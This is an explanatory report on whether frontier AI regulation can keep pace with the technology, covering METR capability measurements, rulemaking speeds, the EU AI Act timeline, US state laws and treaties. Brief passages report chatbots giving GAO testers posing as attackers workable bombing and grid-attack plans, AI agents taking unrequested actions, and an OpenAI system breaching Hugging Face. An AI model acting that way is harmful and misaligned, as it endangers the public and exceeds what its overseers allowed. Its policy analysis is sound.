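# Can regulation of frontier AI keep pace across borders? Evidence and lessons from nuclear and financial regulation

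## What would it mean for regulation to keep pace with AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the few developers that train them. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software, answer questions in chemistry and operate a computer, whereas most earlier AI systems did a single job. Developers train a large neural network, a web of adjustable numerical connections, on very large quantities of data and refine the result. They then test it to find out what it can do, because they do not program its abilities by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, which few organisations can afford. The best known are the American companies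 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. The United States and China together produced almost nine in ten of the notable models of 2024.

A model that leads the field one year is ordinary a year or two later, so a law that defines the frontier by a fixed numerical threshold will gradually come to cover ordinary models and may miss the ones that matter.

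Regulation means rules that a public authority makes binding, and the checks and penalties that enforce them. Typically a legislature passes a statute, an agency writes the detailed requirements and enforces them, and courts settle disputes. Lawyers call this hard law. Soft law consists of standards that are not legally binding but that states or firms face pressure to follow, such as codes of conduct and private technical standards. Much of what governs frontier AI is even softer. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated their own frameworks for managing the risks of their models, and Bengio and colleagues describe most such efforts as voluntary.

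The same review sorts the harms into three classes. Malicious use covers fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from false medical advice to loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks, such as lost jobs and weakened human judgement, come from very wide use of AI. Events in 2026 have made the first two classes more concrete. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a test in which investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, posing as would-be attackers, got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and for an attack on the power grid, each in under 12 hours. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by September OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes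 in which their AI agents did things nobody had asked for. The harms also develop at different speeds, from an attack on a computer network that can do its damage within hours to changes in the labour market that take years.

### Six stages, six delays

To regulate, a government has to notice a risk, agree on a rule, bring it into force, check compliance, enforce it against those who break it, and revise it when circumstances change. Recent policy includes examples of delay at nearly every stage.

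Noticing changes in AI is slow partly because research and review take time. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to issue an interim update to the first International AI Safety Report because a yearly edition could not keep up with the field. The 2026 edition, published in February, drew on evidence from before December 2025. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a preliminary report in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. More frequent reports would still lack information that developers keep to themselves, including much of what they know about their training data, safety problems that arose in training and results on internal tests. Developers also run internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, so outsiders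 may learn of a dangerous ability only after release.

The next step is agreement, where the delay is political. Two members of the US Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, drafted a bipartisan bill in April 2026 to require safety testing of AI models. Five months later, neither it nor dozens of other AI safety proposals had come to a vote, according to Parekh, who cites New York Times reporting. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the best-known general law on AI, in early 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024.

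Adopting a law is followed by a further delay, because firms need time to prepare and officials need time to write the technical detail. The EU has postponed some of the Act's main rules for high-risk systems. Regulators also need people to check compliance. The Commission appointed the Act's 60-member scientific panel on frontier models only in June 2026, and its AI safety unit has about 40 staff. According to UN News's (2026) summary of the UN panel's findings, the companies that develop the technology conduct many of the safety assessments themselves.

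Enforcement can stall even when the facts are known. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI system breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before release in Europe, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the breach. In other cases, it is hard to trace a harm to an accountable party because responsibility is spread among the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, and the user.

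Revision is the stage legislators most easily forget. The law professor Gary Marchant found an example in US air-quality law. Congress tied the requirements for polluted areas to an ozone standard without allowing for changes in that standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. Enforcing the old requirements after an update would have produced absurd results.

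"Too slow" can therefore mean six different things, and the remedies differ. A quicker vote in Congress doesn't help an agency that has no inspectors, and hiring inspectors doesn't fix a rule that measures the wrong quantity. Governments usually take the stages one after another with a new technology, so the delays add up. But a legislature can do some of the work early by granting standing powers, which are legal powers given in advance that let a regulator act as soon as a defined event occurs. That way, the slow process of reaching agreement is finished before the danger appears.

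### The pacing problem

Scholars use the term "pacing problem" for what Marchant, who teaches at Arizona State University, defined as technology outrunning governance and regulation (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argued that technologies are developing at an accelerating pace while the law is, if anything, slowing down, with legislatures deadlocked, agency procedures more rigid, and courts no faster than before. He concluded that this leaves some problems under frameworks that no longer fit them and others without any meaningful oversight.

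A later essay by Technology Liberation Front (2018) names a social cause of regulatory lag alongside the technical and political ones. People quickly make new tools part of their daily lives and then expect better ones. A government that regulates late therefore faces users who would resent losing the product, as well as technology that has changed.

Some of the delay is deliberate and defensible, though. The American Academy of Actuaries points to an "information problem". Regulators who write rules at the first sign of an innovation may find that it fails to catch on, or that they have regulated too much or too little. Marchant's favourite example of delay is nanotechnology. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalled discussions 15 years earlier in which some participants insisted that only hard law could govern it, and he observed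 that the United States still had no law specific to it. This is good evidence that legislatures can take a very long time, but not that the lack of a statute did any harm.

In his introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), a collection on the pacing problem, Andrew Askland gave two reasons why the law should not wait until a technology matters. First, lawmakers who follow a technology from its early days find it easier to understand when it reaches the market. Second, technologies become "locked in" once other systems depend on their design. Changing the design is then difficult or impossible, even if a better path was clear at the start.

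### Acting early and acting late

Lock-in is one half of the dilemma of control, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. In a technology's early stages, society can still steer it, but nobody knows enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

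Collingridge proposed ways to deal with this dilemma. He looked for decisions that people could correct later without too much expense or difficulty, and he recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that still perform acceptably when someone has made a mistake, and managing entrenchment as it happens. On this view, a system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain, with some justification, that authors who cite the dilemma seldom engage with these remedies.

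Frontier AI fits the description of entrenchment fairly well. Applications in healthcare, finance and education depend on a small number of models, and repairing a fault in a deployed model disrupts everything built on it. In one respect, frontier AI is a worse case than Collingridge's. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained numerical values so that anyone can run a copy, and no one can recall those copies. Late control of such a model may therefore be partly impossible, however much a government spends.

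International scientific reports on AI have their own version, the "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues write that a government that acts too early may entrench measures that fail or do harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The UN panel warned in a press release, as given in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that once the evidence is clear it may be too late to act on it. UN News reports a slightly different worry, that the technology may have moved on by then. Collingridge assumed that people eventually learn what a technology does but then struggle to change it. If the technology has moved on, the late evidence describes a model that few people still use. The panel estimates that the complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked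 AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), so a study that takes a year would end roughly two or three doublings behind.

The two bodies' agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. But the case for a tension between knowledge and control does not depend on either body. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that this tension is more fundamental than Collingridge's formulation, which stressed the order of events, and notes that other scholars have emphasised uncertainty instead. Waiting alone may therefore not give a cautious regulator the knowledge it seeks.

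### Three tests of keeping pace

The most literal test is whether governments write rules as fast as models change. It compares the time a rule takes to go from proposal to taking effect with the time frontier AI takes to change enough to make the rule unsuitable. This test is hard to meet, because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month while major legislation takes years. Governments could also meet it with bad laws. People need predictable rules to plan around, and a rulebook that changed every quarter would make planning difficult. Even Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga, who want oversight to update continuously, deny in *Agile AI governance* that speed is the aim in itself.

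Rules might instead stay valid when models change. A rule meets this standard if, applied as written to the next generation of models, it still covers the right developers and still requires something useful of them. John Nay and Troy Paredes, who are both at the company Norm Ai and keen to see AI adopted, write in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI’s Frontier* that a goal such as protecting investors can stand while the specific requirements that once served it go out of date. An example is the compute threshold, an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which legal duties apply. Developers have since learned to improve results by using more computation when a model answers a question, which a measure of training computation misses. Writing a rule early doesn't guarantee that it will last either. The European Commission proposed the AI Act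 18 months before ChatGPT appeared, with uses such as facial recognition in mind.

Broad principles go out of date more slowly than specific numbers, but Ruth Carter and Marchant, in a chapter of the 2011 book, warned that their flexibility leaves firms unsure what the law requires. They also warned that principles can become rigid over time, until they work like the detailed rules they replaced.

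People in danger will care less about how quickly rules are drafted than about whether authorities can act before serious harm spreads. By this measure, regulation keeps pace if the time from first warning to an effective order is shorter than the time from first warning to widespread damage. A country with a slow legislature can do well if it granted standing powers years ago, while one that legislates quickly can do badly if its regulator learns of the danger only from news reports. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded, so authorities need to act earlier. This is one argument for pre-release review, in which an outside body tests a model before the developer makes it available.

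### Why borders add delay

International rules pass through the same stages, but with more parties at each. A legislature can outvote a reluctant member, but a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so one important state's refusal can make an agreement worthless. Many countries are waiting to see what approach the United States and China take, and at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 President Trump said the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control the technology. The parties must also negotiate how to verify compliance, because a government that regards AI as a strategic asset will hesitate to slow its own developers unless it can tell that rivals are doing the same.

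Purely national rules avoid those negotiations, but some AI activity may escape them. Companies build a system in one country and offer it in many others, and it may cause harm in a country that had no say in its design. Developers can also engage in regulatory arbitrage, moving an activity to the place or legal form with the weakest rules. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, has said that Europe could have the best regulations in the world and nothing to regulate if the United States and China keep all the leading AI companies.

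A single global rulebook is not always better. Bengio and colleagues list drawbacks of coordination, including a loss of sovereignty, fewer chances to try different approaches, and less freedom to adapt rules to local conditions. But Kenneth Abbott, also writing in the 2011 book, argued that a framework convention, a treaty that sets up common institutions and procedures, would help states with little regulatory capacity respond sooner than they could alone. The current variety of approaches has produced little learning. By the UN panel's count, more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines exist worldwide, and hardly anyone tests whether they work.

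Nuclear energy and finance are the usual comparisons because governments in both fields have long tried to contain dangers that cross borders. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into states to check that nuclear material is not used for weapons, so its work is relevant to questions of consent and verification. Financial supervisors deal with private firms that invent products faster than legislatures write rules. The chief executives of three AI companies drew on these fields, and on aviation, in their 2026 proposals for an AI regulator.

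## How fast are frontier AI capabilities growing?

The best-known measure of how fast frontier AI is improving comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a human expert needs, and calls the result a time horizon. Ordinary benchmarks report the share of questions a model answers correctly, which stops being informative once models approach 100%. The time the horizon takes to double is the figure most relevant to regulators.

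### How METR measures a time horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each one is self-contained and has clear success criteria that a computer can check. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks, it uses estimates. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools and take many steps, attempts each task six times.

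Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling curve to each model's results. It is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, p(t) is the predicted chance that the model succeeds, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as t increases. The time horizon h is the value of t at which p(t) is one half. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

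A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The agent usually finishes sooner, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Its chance of success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The experts used for comparison are closer to new hires or freelancers than to employees who already know the project.

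### Doubling times

METR's original data, released in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The trend over the whole period hardly changed, but the estimate of recent growth rose.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
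|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (interval 162–223) | 197 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A forecast of how capable models will be when a bill takes effect depends heavily on which year the trend line starts. Over two years, a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 13, one of 131 days by about 48, and one of 89 days by nearly 300.

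Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. With the enlarged task set, METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and both changes make the trend steeper. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested the effect of errors in the human completion times, which METR treats as exactly known. Allowing for these errors changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore better established than any one model's time horizon, which is the figure a legal threshold set in hours would depend on.

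It is also unclear whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same gain in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, whereas difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour, so part of the fast growth since 2023 may have come from passing through this easier range. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that there is no scale of AI capability on which each unit always represents the same improvement, the way each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. Claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or has stalled therefore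 depend on which measure is plotted.

### Models outgrow the tests

By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It had few long tasks, and had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 it expected to take eight hours or more. Testing a model also takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't manage to test every important release. Even a specialist organisation is therefore slow to notice change.

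In November, METR responded with a new set of measurements, published by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new set added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

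The likely reason is how developers train their models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, which is straightforward when a computer can check a proof or run a program, but difficult when success is vague or takes months to confirm. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a similar view from other data in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. It found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that work which is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

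How far the gains carry over to ordinary work is therefore disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark extrapolations with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI is used inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's benchmark figures are conversions from another index rather than horizons METR measured, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But conversion alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, and the gap is consistent with METR's findings on judgment. For regulators, this means a model can be highly advanced at writing exploits, where a computer can confirm success, and still manage a long project poorly.

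### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

The evidence above concerns models that outsiders can test. Finding out whether AI is now speeding up AI development requires evidence from inside the companies. The answer matters for regulation because if the doubling time kept shrinking, no timetable for revising rules could keep up. METR got an unusually close look at one developer, Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither asked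 for nor received the chance to try unreleased models itself.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and METR said a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

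METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, a compute threshold would not detect it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR considered this very loose evidence.

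A twelvefold gain for researchers is consistent with a twofold gain in progress, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not take part in the investigation. Capability depends on the amount of training computation and on how efficiently researchers use it. If computation grows at its old rate, doubling the overall pace requires efficiency to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Efficiency in turn depends on both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. Under a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in efficiency, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The model is crude, but it helps explain why a large change in how people work can produce only a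 modest change in the trend.

A rival explanation does not depend on help from AI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's trend roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and that Anthropic's showed no such jump until late 2025. Anthropic may have received the same one-off benefit later. The lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers combined is consistent with this explanation. However, Brinsa reports that the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible to METR than a single jump. If nostalgebraist is right, the pace has risen and will stay at its new level, whereas if Cotra is right it may keep rising.

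Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said these details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between safety and capabilities.

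The episode matters for rules that would take effect when AI starts to accelerate its own development. Anthropic has a voluntary threshold of this kind. The company meets it when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and the increase is plausibly due to automation. Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. The estimate is 1.9, with an interval that extends well to both sides of 2, so the choice of method can decide whether such a rule applies. The developer also holds most of the evidence.

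### How well did experts see this coming?

Rules made in advance depend on forecasts, and informed people have recently guessed too low on these measures. In January 2026, when the leading model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 40 hours as a high estimate. Within weeks, METR estimated that its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, so one more doubling would reach the year-end forecast, with ten months to go. The interval around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which makes the size of the miss uncertain, but Cotra (2026) conceded in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that the forecast had been much too conservative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected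 a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in AI research this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

These are only a few cases, and people tend to write about forecasts that failed. Naam's figures also suggest that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, erred in the opposite direction, with horizons more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. Forecasters have therefore underestimated progress on benchmarks, and some have greatly overestimated progress on practical work. A rule that takes effect at a measured level of capability depends less on these forecasts than one that takes effect on a fixed date.

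### Capability, risk and adoption

These numbers do not measure danger. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, described the link between rising capability and real-world impact as unclear. Doubling the time horizon does not double the likelihood of an attack, because harm also depends on who can use a model, what safeguards surround it and how well the targets defend themselves. One new skill in biology or hacking can also matter more than several doublings elsewhere. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) treats capability and risk as separate questions. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

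Adoption grows at its own pace, and revenue is a rough measure of it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first months of 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of eightfold. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so part of the rise in the combined growth rate came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Revenue can also rise because existing customers use more AI, even if no new hospitals or banks adopt it. Labour-market rules need to follow the spread of AI to new organisations.

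## How long do laws, agency rules and treaties take?

Researchers have measured the speed of rulemaking mostly in the United States, where an official journal, the Federal Register, records when an agency proposes a rule and when it issues the final version. After Congress passes a statute, the agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite public comment and respond to the main comments before the rule becomes binding, a process called notice-and-comment rulemaking.

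### Workplace safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets American workplace safety rules, is the usual example of a slow agency. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office, reviewed the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of 93 months (seven years and nine months) from the first public sign of work to the final rule, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. On average, OSHA took 54 months to publish a proposal and another 39 to issue the final rule.

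OSHA spends much of this time gathering evidence. Courts require it to show, industry by industry, that employers can meet a standard technically and afford to do so. Its staff visit workplaces to collect the data, but generally only where the employer agrees. If they need a survey, designing it and getting White House approval takes at least a year. OSHA also holds public hearings at which opponents may cross-examine witnesses. A change of priorities can delay a half-finished standard for years.

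Deadlines seem to speed up standard-setting. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the standards, and these took 55 months on average, which implies about 100 months for the other 49. But Congress also excused OSHA from some of the usual procedures for at least three of the nine, so the deadlines may not explain all of the difference. OSHA can issue an emergency temporary standard more quickly for urgent dangers, but when GAO reported in 2012, the agency had not done so since 1983 because it found the required evidence too hard to assemble.

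OSHA is not typical. It takes 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a standard, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*.

### Has American rulemaking ossified?

Many scholars of administrative law believe that federal rulemaking as a whole has slowed down. They argue, as Thomas McGarity did in an influential 1992 article, that courts, presidents and Congress have imposed so many requirements on it that it has "ossified", and agencies now take far too long to issue rules or avoid issuing them at all.

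Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this against 2,718 final rules from the Department of the Interior, which looks after national parks, public land and endangered species. They compared rules proposed from 1950 to 1975 with those proposed from 1976 to 1990, when ossification should have set in. In the earlier period, the department finished about 80% of its rules within 200 days of proposing them and about 90% within a year. In the later period, it finished 40% within 200 days and 65% within a year, and took about two years to reach 90%.

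So rulemaking did slow down, but the Yackees doubt that it became too slow. Only 17 rules took five years or more, and the department was issuing over 50% more rules a year than before. It also completed nearly the same share of its proposals, 88% against 89%. Some of the extra time probably went into better explanations, since the average National Park Service proposal grew from 1,161 words to 3,206.

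Data from across the federal government look similar. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013) cites the Yackees' finding that rules took a median of 12 months and a mean of 18 to go from proposal to final rule, and that about one in ten took more than three years. Agencies differed widely, and the median was 3 months at the agency responsible for oceans and weather and 24 months at the Food and Drug Administration.

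Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that such studies start measuring too late, because an agency may have done most of its work before it publishes a proposal, as OSHA does. A study of 90 EPA rules found an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. Pierce also argued that ossification affects only controversial, high-stakes rules, of which there are about a hundred a year, and that averages obscure the effect because they include many routine rules.

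The point about the clock is sound, but Pierce takes it too far in suggesting that most of the Interior Department's rules really took six to eight years. That estimate applies the EPA's ratio to a rule that took two years from proposal to completion, which was slow for the department. For a rule that took one year, the same ratio gives a total of less than four years. The evidence on high-stakes rules is mixed. In the Yackees' data on rules that the White House chose to review, agencies finished half within a year and about three-quarters within 30 months. But the advocacy group Public Citizen put the average for economically significant rules at 2.4 years, and at 3.8 years for those finalised in 2016, according to Safety+Health's *Public Citizen*.

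A binding federal rule on frontier models would almost certainly be controversial and expensive for the companies concerned, so two to four years is a more realistic estimate than the 12-month median. That is in addition to the time Congress needs to pass a statute.

Agencies can go faster if they find "good cause" to skip the proposal, for instance in a public health emergency. They then issue the rule first and usually take comments afterwards. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 128 major rules that agencies issued without a prior proposal, under this exception or others, between January 2013 and January 2025. Of these, 55 responded to COVID-19. Outside the pandemic years, agencies skipped the proposal for two to ten major rules a year. But officials need an emergency they can point to, and many of the risks of AI are still only forecast.

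### The EU AI Act, date by date

Most of the dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Commission proposes EU laws, and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on them with the European Parliament.

| Date | Event | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
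| 6 December 2022 | Council agrees its position | 20 |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | 26 |
| 9 December 2023 | Council and Parliament reach a provisional agreement | 32 |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions apply | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
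| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 79 (originally 63) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products apply | 87 (originally 75) |

The original proposal sorted AI systems by use and set strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and law enforcement. A general-purpose model fits this scheme badly because it has no single use. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* records that the Council's position of December 2022 already included provisions on systems with many purposes. The Council adopted that position six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so national governments must have noticed the gap before the release made it obvious.

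The Parliament's draft of June 2023 was the first to take full account of general-purpose AI, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The subject was among the most controversial in the final negotiations, which ended with a 36-hour session. The result was a parallel track for general-purpose models beside the original risk classes. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) attributes this track mainly to the surprise of ChatGPT.

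ChatGPT's release is arguably a fairer starting point than April 2021 for judging how fast the EU reacted to frontier AI. Duties on general-purpose models began to apply 32 months after the release, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, 44 months after the release. The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to models to evaluate them, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, by which time developers may have withdrawn many of them.

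The high-risk duties, which were in the plan from the start, have taken longer still. The Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, and the amendment became law in July 2026, only days before the first of them would have applied. The law firm Cooley reports that key technical standards were not yet available, so companies had no clear way to show that they complied. The code of practice for general-purpose models also came out two months late. About a year after the deadline for naming supervisory authorities, only a few member states had given the Commission their official contact points, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

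The same organisation calls the amendment swift, and about nine months from proposal to law is fast for the EU. But most of the urgency came from the approaching deadline, and the amendment's main effect was to give companies more time. The new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent is better evidence that EU legislators can act quickly on a specific problem. The Council and Parliament added the ban during the negotiations, and it has applied since 2 December 2026, so it passed through every stage in about a year. Writing technical standards for thousands of different products takes much longer, and a faster vote would not have sped it up.

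### California and New York

American states have moved faster than the EU. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that August. The bill would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and remain able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered, and asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener then introduced a lighter bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It took effect in January 2026.

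New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, about three months after members introduced it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and those changes followed in March 2026. The act is due to take effect in January 2027.

Each state therefore needed just under two years from its first bill to a law in effect, even though California had to start again after a veto. A state legislature doesn't have to satisfy 27 national governments, but the two laws also required less. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) summarises what they ask of the biggest developers, which must make their safety frameworks public and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Many of those companies already had such frameworks, and SB 53 left out the shutdown requirement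 that had helped make SB 1047 contentious.

A light law can be a first step. Illinois has since passed a law that will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will soon begin designating organisations to verify AI risks. If a state wants more detailed rules, its agencies may be able to write them fairly quickly. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders and found that agencies appear to issue many rules without long delays, although agency leaders are not neutral on that subject.

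### Treaties

Agreeing on a treaty's text is often only the halfway point. Governments then sign it, national parliaments or other authorities approve it, and it enters into force once enough states have ratified it. The dates of five well-known treaties show how much the total time can vary.

| Treaty | Negotiations begin | Text adopted | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | 1986 | 1987 | 1989 | about 2 years |
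| Mine Ban Treaty | 1996 | 1997 | 1999 | about 2½ years |
| High seas biodiversity agreement | 2018 | 2023 | 2026 | about 7 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1992 | 1997 | about 17 years |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | 1973 | 1982 | 1994 | about 21 years |

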